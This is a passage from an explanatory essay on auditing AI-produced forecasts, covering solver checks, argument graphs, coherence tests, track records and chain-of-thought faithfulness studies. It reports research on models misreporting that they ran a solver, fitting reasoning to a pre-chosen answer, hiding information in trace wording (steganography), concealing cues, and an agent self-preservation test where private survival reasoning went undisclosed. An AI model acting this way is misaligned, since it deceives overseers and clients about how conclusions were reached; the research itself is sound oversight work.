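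Feng and colleagues say that if the step had read "at most 15", their system would report a contradiction. By their own definitions it should report an ungrounded step, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The slip is small, but it shows that even specialists can misjudge what a formula rules out.

They tested the method on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test | Traces passing | Right when passing | Right overall |
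|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial rule puzzles | 45% | 94% | 76% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 84% | 81% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 80% |

A pass is more informative here than in a count of steps, at least on the puzzles. On the other two tests, a pass adds only three to seven points, and most traces never pass. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for missing premises, the pass rate on tax law dropped to 0.6%, so almost every trace had relied on something it did not state. The list of added premises is therefore perhaps the most useful output for an auditor, who can read it as a list of possible hidden assumptions.

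Formal checking would probably work less well for scenario analysis than for tax law. "Talks have failed" makes a long closure more likely but doesn't imply one, so a solver would mark most such steps as ungrounded. It could still show that 0.12 and 0.012 don't add up to 0.25.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later system of this kind, uses the solver to test each step as the model writes it. If a step scores too low, the model gets the error log and rewrites from that point. The score depends on whether the premises come from the material supplied and on the solver's result, with partial credit when the solver can't decide. Across eight benchmarks and seven models, this improved 133 of 168 measurements. GPT-4o mini, for example, went from 54% to 80% on a set of rule puzzles.

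One of the exceptions was GPT-4o mini on LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions that require logic. The share of its steps that failed verification dropped from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. An organisation that rejects every analysis until it passes should expect some of the same effect, with fewer failed steps but also fewer right answers.

### Arguments with computed strengths

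Logic suits claims that follow with certainty from their premises. For disputed claims, *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model builds a graph of arguments for and against the claim, and a formula computes the verdict. The model writes one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it and, if the user wants more depth, does the same for each of those arguments. It then gives every argument a score between 0 and 1. The claim itself starts at either a neutral 0.5 or a score the model chooses.

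The formula first combines the supporters into a single number, s, by multiplying together the amounts by which each falls short of 1 and subtracting the product from 1. It does the same for the attackers, giving a. If b is the claim's starting score, its final strength is:

- b + (1 − b)(s − a) when support is stronger
- b − b(a − s) when attack is stronger

Above 0.5, the system labels the claim true.

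Suppose the claim is that the port will close for more than 30 days. The supporter, "courts rarely stop dock strikes", scores 0.6. The attacker, "the dockworkers' contract has a year to run", scores 0.8. From a neutral start, the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4, and the label is "false". A user who thinks the contract offers little protection can cut the attacker's score to 0.5, which raises the strength to 0.55 and changes the label to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes cannot move the claim's strength in the wrong direction, so raising the score of an argument in favour cannot lower it. There is no such guarantee when a user argues with a chatbot. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) offers the approach as an interactive system.

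In this design the argument does produce the answer, because the formula uses nothing else. But the model doesn't explain why it gives a score of 0.8, so the step that nobody can inspect is now the scoring instead of the verdict. A client could also easily mistake a strength of 0.4 for a 40% chance of closure, which it is not.

The formula also counts each argument separately, even when one repeats another. If the model repeats its point by adding "judges seldom order dockworkers back", also at 0.6, combined support rises to 0.84 and the claim's strength to 0.52, which flips the label. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) describe a remedy in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, although they designed it for combining the graphs of several agents. Their software merges arguments that are similar enough and that all support or all attack the same point,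 then gives the merged argument the average or the highest of their scores. In the port case, either score would bring the claim's strength back to 0.4. They tested the system on two sets of forecasting questions and found that combining agents can improve accuracy, especially with three agents.

This line of work addressed forecasting before language models began producing the arguments. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) describes a framework in which people or programs propose a probability and others argue for raising or lowering it. The framework flags behaviour that its rules define as irrational before it combines the forecasts.

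The method's record on accuracy is mixed. Freedman and colleagues found it about as accurate as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o judged medical claims correctly 85% of the time when asked directly, compared with 83% for the best argumentative version. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports a worse result. The original method scored about 65% at predicting outcomes, such as which side won, across six sets of debates and similar discussions, while asking the model directly scored 74%.

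Han and colleagues' own version reached 78% accuracy. It takes its arguments from the perspectives of the people who spoke in the debate, and it takes the claim's starting score from a separate model built to choose between set answers. That model was 77% accurate by itself, and accuracy fell when Han and colleagues replaced its score with a neutral 0.5. So the graph added less than two points to the separate model's accuracy. Someone reading the finished graph would see a full debate and might not realize how much the answer depended on the starting score.

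### Designs for intelligence work

Intelligence analysts need to know which report supports which claim. The dynamic evidence tree was an early attempt to have software track this. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave a model the reports from three exercises used in training and competitions, in date order. The model condensed each report into a "dot". Software then searched for related dots, and the model filtered the results and combined those that belonged together under a new "hypothesis dot", which kept links to the reports beneath it. In one exercise, this process produced four hypotheses from 41 reports.

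The trees helped the models separate relevant reports from noise. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores were 0.81 with the trees and 0.65 with grouping the reports by similarity in one exercise, 0.78 and 0.72 in another, and 0.65 and 0.56 in the third. But the narratives the models wrote from the trees were superficial and missed the implied plot. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so that finding is dated. The links are still a good idea because they let an auditor go straight from a hypothesis to its reports, though not to the model's reasons for grouping those reports.

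A 2026 proposal, The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, would go much further and make the structured record the product, with the written report as one of several ways to view it. As analysts work, they would record as data how reliable a source is, how credible its information is, how much weight it deserves and how it bears on other events. Each entry would include its source, the system action that brought it up and the analysts' decisions about it. Nobody could revise an entry afterwards. Once the outcomes were known, the organisation could score the forecasts and trace a bad one to a particular weight or link.

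The proposal comes from practitioners who are building such a system, and they acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated it over a long track record. They claim that it makes accuracy measurable, but not that it makes analysts more accurate. Their schema records the judgments of human analysts and leaves out the model's. A model's account of its own reasoning, they write, "cannot be relied upon as a faithful record" of why it reached a conclusion. So even some of the strongest advocates of structured reasoning in intelligence analysis do not think that putting a model's stated reasons into a structure would make them reliable.

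That is a fair objection to treating a model's reasons as an explanation, but a weaker one to using the structure to find errors, because a wrong total is wrong regardless of what produced it.

### Three rules for the port tree

A scenario tree is already half-way to a checkable form. An organisation that received many of them could start with three audit rules:

1. The branches at each node sum to one.
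2. Every probability cites a source or carries the label "assumption".
3. The final figure equals the tree's total, to the nearest percentage point.

The last rule includes a tolerance because of the formula tasks. If it required exact equality, a tree that came to 0.132 with a conclusion of "13%" would fail.

The port tree breaks all three rules. Only the first node, strike or no strike, has branches that sum to one. The other four steps give a single outcome each, so the model would have to add the missing branches, such as "talks succeed: 0.5" and "a court order ends the strike: 0.4", and state what happens to the port in each case. This is useful because an analyst who sees "talks succeed" may well ask whether successful talks could take five weeks. If they could, some of those strikes belong in the total as well.

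The tree's six unsourced probabilities all break the second rule. The model can easily fix this by labelling each one an assumption. The tree then passes, but the client can see that it contains no evidence. Where the model cites a document, simple software can confirm that the document exists, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the number. Software can apply the third rule to detect the gap between 13% and 25% in a fraction of a second.

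The rules miss the assumption that a strike will last more than 30 days unless a court stops it, because the tree has no node for how long a strike lasts. An organisation could add a fourth rule requiring a reason why each final outcome counts as a "yes" to the client's question, but someone would have to think of the problem first. Leng and colleagues compare audits to software tests, which also catch only the faults someone thought of.

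### What can go wrong with the form

Translating a sentence into a form software can check can change its meaning, as contracts show. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines what strictly follows from clauses in real non-disclosure agreements. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that spoken information may be confidential, but Wang and colleagues say that this does not strictly follow, because the clause does not state that speech is a form of disclosure. When they relabelled 400 examples by this standard, 89 conclusions that the original annotators had treated as settled became undecided.

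The five models that Wang and colleagues tested left out assumptions that a conclusion needed and added others that the contract did not contain. A worse problem emerged when the researchers prompted each model to classify the examples by running the solver, then ran the solver themselves on the same translations. In 15.3% of cases, the best model reported a definite verdict when the solver's actual result was "undecided". The worst model did so in 52.5% of cases, or 28.6% excluding translations that would not run. An auditor should therefore run the solver independently and ignore any claim by the model to have run it.

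A strict procedure can do worse than an informal judgment when it is applied to a poor translation. The models' own verdicts were often more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the correct label 83% of the time when it gave the verdict itself, against 74.5% when the solver worked from its translation.

One reply is to translate less at a time. *Prove What You Can* (2026) keeps a proof's claims in ordinary language and translates each step separately, with only that step's supports as premises, so a bad translation should spoil one step and not the whole proof. *VeryTrace* (2026) combines fixed checks with audits by a language model, and reports where in the trace each error lies. Wang and colleagues suggest a method that would suit scenario analysis better, though they have not tested it yet. A solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "undecided"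 into a definite answer, and a lawyer could accept or reject them. For the labour branch, the solver might return "every strike that no court stops lasts more than 30 days", which is the assumption the three rules missed.

Reasoning can also be valid in form and still have false premises. Feng and colleagues point out that their system might accept a chain of reasoning that depends on the sky being purple, so they add a model judge to screen the premises. *Grading the Graders* (2026) observes that re-computing a result "certifies the computation rather than the answer". The clearest case comes from Leng and colleagues, who prompted an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model to use their format. Fewer than 2% of its traces on the rule tasks broke the "one evaluation per rule" requirement, but it got only 31% of the answers right. It set out the steps correctly and then carried them out badly. Defenders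 can fairly say that they never promised true premises. The form gives an expert a short list to check, which for the completed port tree would be ten numbers.

It is less clear whether scenario analysis has enough rules to check. A fixed rulebook helps in tax law. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) turned tax forms into programs, tested each cell against returns that people had written, and repaired the errors. The best model working alone was 66% accurate, and the system with cell-by-cell checks was 100% accurate on 51 new returns. Each cell on a tax form has a definition that someone can look up, but scenario analysts have no comparable document that lists, for example, the ways a port can close.

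The three port rules avoid this difficulty because they concern how to write a forecast, and they would apply equally to a coup or a bank run. However, they contain no information about ports. Specialists would have to supply rules with more content, such as "consider a cyberattack on any port with automated cranes", and these would go out of date as ports changed. Such rules would also suit routine questions best, but clients often commission scenario analysis because the situation is new.

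Finally, a model may choose an answer first and fill in the form afterwards. Suppose it has taken 25% from an insurer's note and needs a tree that satisfies the three rules. It can raise the chance of a strike from 0.4 to 0.82, label that an assumption and change nothing else. The labour branch becomes 0.246 and the storm branch 0.0036, so the total rounds to 25%. The tree now satisfies all three rules, even though it is further from the evidence than the tree that failed.

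An organisation can make this harder by having software calculate the total, as the argument graphs do, and by locking each probability before the model gives a conclusion. The model can still choose its inputs to reach a particular total, but the adjustment then has to appear in a written probability. A reader who knows that the dockworkers' contract has a year to run can ask why the estimated probability of a strike has doubled.

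## The view that trust should rest on behaviour and track record

A model that raises the chance of a strike from 0.4 to 0.82 can satisfy every rule for the port tree without improving its estimate. Some people therefore give little weight to what a model writes and judge it by how it behaves, much as people judge a barometer. They check whether the model's answers change sensibly when the inputs change, whether the answers agree with each other, and how often they are right.

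Part of the case comes from inside the intelligence profession. In a March 2026 review in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Barnes found models unable to meet Kent's standard and traced the failure to how they work. Engineers can read a model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts, but they can't fully explain why the weights take those values. The usual questions about a source don't help either, because a model has no motive to uncover. Barnes doubts that better engineering will solve this, and would treat models as objects of analysis until they can show how they reach their conclusions.

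Someone who judges by behaviour can accept all of that and still use the model's estimates. An experienced forecaster may be unable to explain a hunch, but a client who has scored a few hundred of the forecaster's hunches knows roughly how much to trust the next one.

### Changing one input

A counterfactual rerun needs many runs both before and after the change, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the auditor halves the chance of a strike, which should lower the tree's total by 5.6 percentage points, and the answers have a standard deviation of 6 points. With five runs on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 6 × √(2/5), or 3.8 points, so the auditor could easily miss the drop. With 50 runs on each side, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the drop is easy to detect.

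Averages can also mislead, so the auditor needs to see the whole distribution of answers. If half the new runs drop from 25% to 5% and the other half stay at 25%, the average falls to 15%, although no run gave an answer near 15%.

Models usually pass the easiest version of this test. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) added a sentence to each of 240 everyday inferences that made the conclusion either more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 set-ups, the added sentence moved the model's probability in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. When the sentence began "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the movement shrank by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the set-ups. Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, but in several set-ups the hearsay wording also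 produced more movements in the wrong direction. An auditor who replaces "the contract has a year to run" with "union sources say the contract has lapsed" is therefore changing both the contract's status and how the information is attributed.

Jhang had no standard for how far the probabilities should move. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, built one with two computer games and a disease simulator. They saved each simulated world at a chosen moment, replayed it 1,000 times and counted how often each outcome occurred. In the strategy game Freeciv, they asked 24 models for a probability, revealed one true fact about what happened next, and asked again. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their probabilities in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the changes was so far off that, across all the questions, the new answers were on average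 no more accurate than the old ones. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones.

A port audit should therefore check whether the answer fell by about 5.6 points, not just whether it fell. The tree gives the expected size of the change, so it is useful here even to someone who distrusts it.

In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for customers of its forecasting service, FutureSearch explains that the service forecasts an outcome with and without a condition, and that nearly identical results mean the condition doesn't affect the outcome. Such results could also mean that the model ignored the condition, and the output doesn't show which is the case.

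A changed input may also be evidence of an outcome without being a cause of it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a party that is more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad. Its victory then predicts a bad economy without causing one. If shipping lines book berths at other ports, that is evidence of a long closure, because the lines may know something, but the bookings don't cause the closure. The prompt has to make clear whether the new input is news or something the client intends to do.

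None of this shows whether the change in the answer passed through the written tree, which takes experiments that alter the trace itself.

### A hundred runs of one analysis

Repeating an analysis is informative even when the question stays the same. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, ran a GPT-5 pipeline 100 times on one question and compared the results with a human-led study. Both used Vester's sensitivity model, a method for finding what drives a complicated system. Analysts list the factors, score from 0 to 3 how strongly each one affects every other, and add up how much influence each factor exerts and receives. They use these totals to classify each factor as "active" (mostly exerts influence), "reactive" (mostly receives it), "critical" (does a lot of both) or "buffering" (does little of either).

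The human study, by the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, covered the transport of clothes from China to the Nordic countries and listed 26 factors.

| Measure | Average | Range over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human study's 26 factors that the pipeline also found | 55.5% | 23% to 81% |
| The 18 transport factors among them | 62.9% | 28% to 94% |
| The 8 factors internal to the company | 38.8% | 0% to 75% |
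| Model judge's score out of 100 (human study: 93) | 93 | 77 to 98 |

Nearly every run identified fuel prices as a factor. But a client who paid for a single run might have received four-fifths of the human study's factors or less than a quarter of them, with no way to tell which. When factors matched, the pipeline gave them the same role as the human study only 57% of the time. This disagreement is serious because a manager looking for something to act on needs to know whether a factor is active or reactive.

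The model judge's scores hardly reflected this variation. Pehlke and Jansen take the scores as evidence that the pipeline had mastered the form of the method, but the judge was a version of GPT-5 grading GPT-5's work. It also awarded an average of 11.2 points out of 14 for scenario design, although the pipeline omits the method's scenario and simulation steps.

The match rates also have weaknesses. Software counted two factors as the same if their names were close enough in meaning, and one broad factor could match several narrow ones. The human study also reflects only one group's opinion, and Pehlke and Jansen rightly point out that another group of experts might have produced a different list. Nobody held the workshop 100 times, so it's unclear whether the pipeline varies more than people do. Repeated runs would be equally useful for war games, where a model may escalate in one run and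 negotiate in the next.

### Checking that probabilities agree

Suppose the model, asked in separate sessions, gives a probability of 0.25 to a long closure and 0.80 to no long closure. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, a person who bought both tickets would pay $1.05 and get back $1, whatever happened at the port. A set of bets that guarantees one side a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities allow no Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, meaning they all fit a single probability distribution.

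Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated test on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extending earlier work by Fluri and colleagues. Their software generates logically related questions, asks the model each one separately and checks the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the probability of a strike, times the probability of a long closure given a strike, must equal the probability of both. In the port tree, that product is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so a model that gave "a strike and a long closure" a probability of 0.2 in a new session would break the rule.

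The test also measures how bad a violation is. If a model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the violation is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This score is zero when p and q add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues fail a pair that scores 0.01 or more, which is about the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The port pair scores 0.0036, so it would pass, even though betting on those forecasts loses money on every outcome. The test allows some tolerance because forecasts vary a little between runs. It is stricter near 0 and 1, where 0.01 and 0.89 score 0.057, although their sum is also off by 0.1.

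OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the test of opposites on more than half of the questions. Across the models and prompts that Paleka and colleagues tried, more coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation depended on the rule. For the multiplication rule, the correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the test of opposites, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Part of the link exists because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

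Coherence is a poor substitute for accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the rules, and a model that gave 0.6 to closure and 0.4 to no closure would be perfectly coherent but probably badly wrong. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to fit particular rules, the answers became more coherent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. Training for accuracy may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on forecast outcomes also made it more coherent, though they had not aimed for that.

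Newer models still have the problem, some much more than others. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models 14 overlapping questions about the next day's return on a stock, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They then computed the largest guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against each model's answers. It ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. By the same measure, the port pair would yield 2.5 cents. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones were generally more accurate.

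The way questions are asked makes a large difference to a model's coherence. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the requester felt optimistic, or that the requester's phone battery was at 70%. Some irrelevant remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold, while putting all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated that profit. A client who wants a usable set of probabilities should therefore ask all the questions together. An auditor should ask them in separate sessions, because a model that can see every question can make its answers fit each other, just as it can adjust a tree to match a total.

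### Scoring forecasts against events

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the port stays open, a 25% forecast of closure scores 0.0625 and a 13% forecast scores 0.0169. If it closes, they score 0.5625 and 0.7569.

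The outcome at one port in one year is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If the true chance is 13%, a forecaster who answers 13% will beat one who answers 25% by an average of only 0.0144 per question in Brier score. That lead would reach two standard errors only after about 125 independent questions of this kind.

Easy questions produce low scores too. If one port in 20 closes for a month each year, a forecaster who gives 5% to every port will score 0.0475 without knowing anything about any particular port. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with the base rate, how often events of that type happen, as well as with each other.

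The best AI systems now have records close to those of the best human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model on its ForecastBench test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026.

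Critics dispute that comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the systems are being compared with human performance at one past date. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) examined the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets and similar platforms, where forecasters receive the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, none clearly beat it, and most would have scored better by copying it.

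The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals, a statistical tie. The bots had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 behind in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with top human forecasters, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

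These records belong to particular systems. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised ones. A company whose chatbot wrote the port tree without searching for information can't use Cassi's record as evidence of its chatbot's reliability. It should also check whether a record comes from questions that were still open when the system answered them. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting tests on questions that have already resolved, because information about the outcome can leak into them.

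### What a record leaves out

Forecasters mostly build track records on questions that resolve within weeks or months. A scenario about 2045 can't be scored in time to help anyone, and an exploratory set of equally plausible stories has no probabilities to score.

Scenario trees are also harder to score because most of their numbers are conditional. The 0.6 for "no court order ends the strike" can be scored only if a strike begins and talks fail, which has a 20% chance according to the tree. An organisation would have to ask about some 625 ports to get 125 scores for such a number. Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year ago and found them significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 still thought models were weaker than top superforecasters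 at such questions.

A model that does well on average can also make large errors about unusual events. In a city-building game, Lee and colleagues asked models about rare events with an average true probability of 1.5%. Every model overestimated the probability, with averages from 5% to 30%, although the more capable models did so less. Models also underestimated how large things can become. A well-calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile should be too low at most a quarter of the time. The models' 75th percentile was too low 56% of the time when forecasting 150 turns ahead in Freeciv, and 82% of the time when forecasting historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead. A client relying on such a model might spend too much preparing for the storm branch and still be unready for a storm's actual size.

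For unprecedented events, there may be no relevant record. A system with an excellent record on strikes, for example, may never have faced a question about a cyberattack on a port's cranes. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one. A single 5% event proves little, but Alexander points to many misses in the same direction.

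Simulated worlds partly avoid these limits, since a researcher can replay them until the condition occurs, or run the same epidemic with and without a vaccine. With the vaccine, all 23 of the models that Lee and colleagues ranked beat a forecast that ignored it. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same written report. It's also uncertain how well skill in simulations transfers, since the ranking of models in the simulated worlds correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus but at only 0.37 with that on ForecastBench.

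When a scenario is distant, auditors can score the model's forecasts of early indicators instead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. The port's client could similarly ask the model in January how likely it is that the union will hold a strike ballot by March, that the bill restricting court orders will pass by May, and that shipping lines will book berths elsewhere by June.

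By July the client would have three scores, and perhaps a reason to revise the tree. That is far too few to establish a record, so the client would want the same questions asked about many ports. Accuracy about ballots and bills may also be weak evidence that a model can predict how long a strike will last once it starts. The indicators cover only the branches that somebody thought to include, so a model could get all three right and still miss a cyberattack that closes the port.

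## Does the written reasoning produce the conclusion?

A counterfactual rerun does not show whether the written tree contributed to the answer, because the model may react to the new input directly and then write a tree to match. If the tree produced the 25%, fixing the addition should fix the answer, but if the 25% came from an insurer's note, an analyst could correct every number in the tree without removing the source of the error.

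### How a trace can mislead

In the most familiar failure, the model writes a justification for an answer it has already reached. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps of working that ended in 4, some of them using invented arithmetic, and an analysis of its internals found that those steps had little effect on the answer. A reader who checked the arithmetic would have caught the error, but the port tree that raises the chance of a strike to 0.82 contains no such error.

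Text can also help a model compute something without describing the computation. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, a word or piece of a word, so it can do more when it has more text. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which adding filler such as dots let models solve problems they had previously failed. A page about dock strikes might help a model in the same way, but unlike the dots, it would look to a reader like the model's reasoning.

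A model could also encode information in its choice of words, for instance by writing "walkout" instead of "strike" when it is going to give a high figure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists this practice, called steganography, among documented failures and cites work by Skaf and colleagues showing that models can learn it when training supervises the text of their reasoning. Reading the trace for its meaning won't reveal such a code, but rewording the trace should destroy it.

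### Planting a cue

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and select the cases where the model's answer follows the cue. They then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues) reports the 2026 experiment closest to scenario analysis. Its questions include matters of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue reveals a preference, such as the user's politics. It is either a short summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up.

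Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. They counted a trace as faithful only if the model wrote that it would tailor its answer to the preference, because a model can mention a preference without admitting that it is acting on it. Every model admitted tailoring its answer less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when it had to infer the preference than when the preference was stated. The difference between the user's message and the tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also measured how often, among all cases with a cue, the answer followed the preference but the trace did not admit it. This happened more often with the tool in every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between tool and user's message on this measure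 by at most 7 points.

If the pattern for preferences also holds for figures, a model that finds the insurer's note through a search is less likely to acknowledge relying on it than one whose user pasted the note into the prompt. But some of the apparent concealment may be coincidence. Each question had cues for both sides, so an answer could match a cue the model had ignored, and the model would then have had no reason to mention that cue in its trace. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but a model can take a position in one run and not in another.

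#### Traces and final answers

Auditors often see only the final answer, which tends to omit more than the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Keyword searches of the trace and the answer gave these results:

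| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with the keywords appearing in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. The true gap may be smaller, because the searches are crude. "Source", "pattern" and "consistent" count as acknowledgments of one hint or another, and a long trace is more likely than a short answer to contain them by chance.

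Models also leave out reasons that nobody planted. *SurvAIval* (2026), a test of self-preservation in AI agents, compares the agents' private reasoning with their messages to the human they worked for. A judge found self-preservation in 79 of the episodes with GPT-OSS-120B. In 35 of those, the model's private reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but its messages to the human disclosed this in only 17. Clients therefore have a reason to ask for the reasoning trace as well as the report.

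#### Why the rates disagree

A faithfulness rate depends heavily on who or what reads the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The results for one model, DeepSeek-R1, show how far apart published figures can be:

| How the traces were classified | DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness |
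|---|---|
| Text patterns | 91.6% |
| Text patterns, then a panel of three model judges | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 74.8% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), with their own prompts and judge | 39% |

The last row also reflects a different version of the model, so the judge does not account for the whole difference. But the first three rows describe identical text. The classifiers differed most on hints that appealed to a professor's opinion, where the panel method classified 97% of traces as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 54% as faithful. In 883 of those cases only the panel method counted the trace as faithful, and in two cases only Claude did. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether mentioning the hint was enough for a trace to count as faithful. The choice of classifier can also change how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B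 ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude.

An auditor who reads "the insurer puts this at 25%" in a port trace may also be unable to tell from the words alone how the model used the insurer's note. The model may have relied on it, or it may have finished its own estimate and mentioned the note as a check.

Researchers have used planted cues since 2023, when Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy dropped by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the question therefore can't have affected the answer only through the trace, since a feature that appeared in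 none of the traces changed the answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged planted hints about 25% of the time. Both findings concern old models, and Young's comparison is a reason not to treat the 25% figure as a fixed property of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Changing the trace

Planted cues show what a trace leaves out, but a researcher has to change the text of the trace to find out whether the written reasoning affected the conclusion.

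#### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

An influential 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues used three kinds of change, which an auditor could apply to the port analysis as follows:

- Cut the trace short after the first branch and ask for a figure. If the model already answers 25%, it did not need the rest.
- Insert an error by changing the labour branch from 0.12 to 0.012. A model that adds up its branches should now answer about 2%.
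- Reword the trace without changing its meaning. If the answer moves, the original wording may have carried something that a reader would miss.

Lanham and colleagues found that models could often reach the right answer even after their written reasoning was damaged. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144. It still answers 12 when that step is deleted.

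However, an answer can stay the same even if the deleted step mattered the first time, because networks often have several ways to reach the same result and can use another when researchers disable one. A model may also notice a planted error and correct it without saying so. Arcuschin and colleagues documented models doing this with their own mistakes, as when a trace gives a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. Models may also react oddly to edited text because they would not have written it themselves.

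#### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid unnatural text by having the model write every version itself. Their method measures the effect of one sentence:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, discard every run in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
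4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

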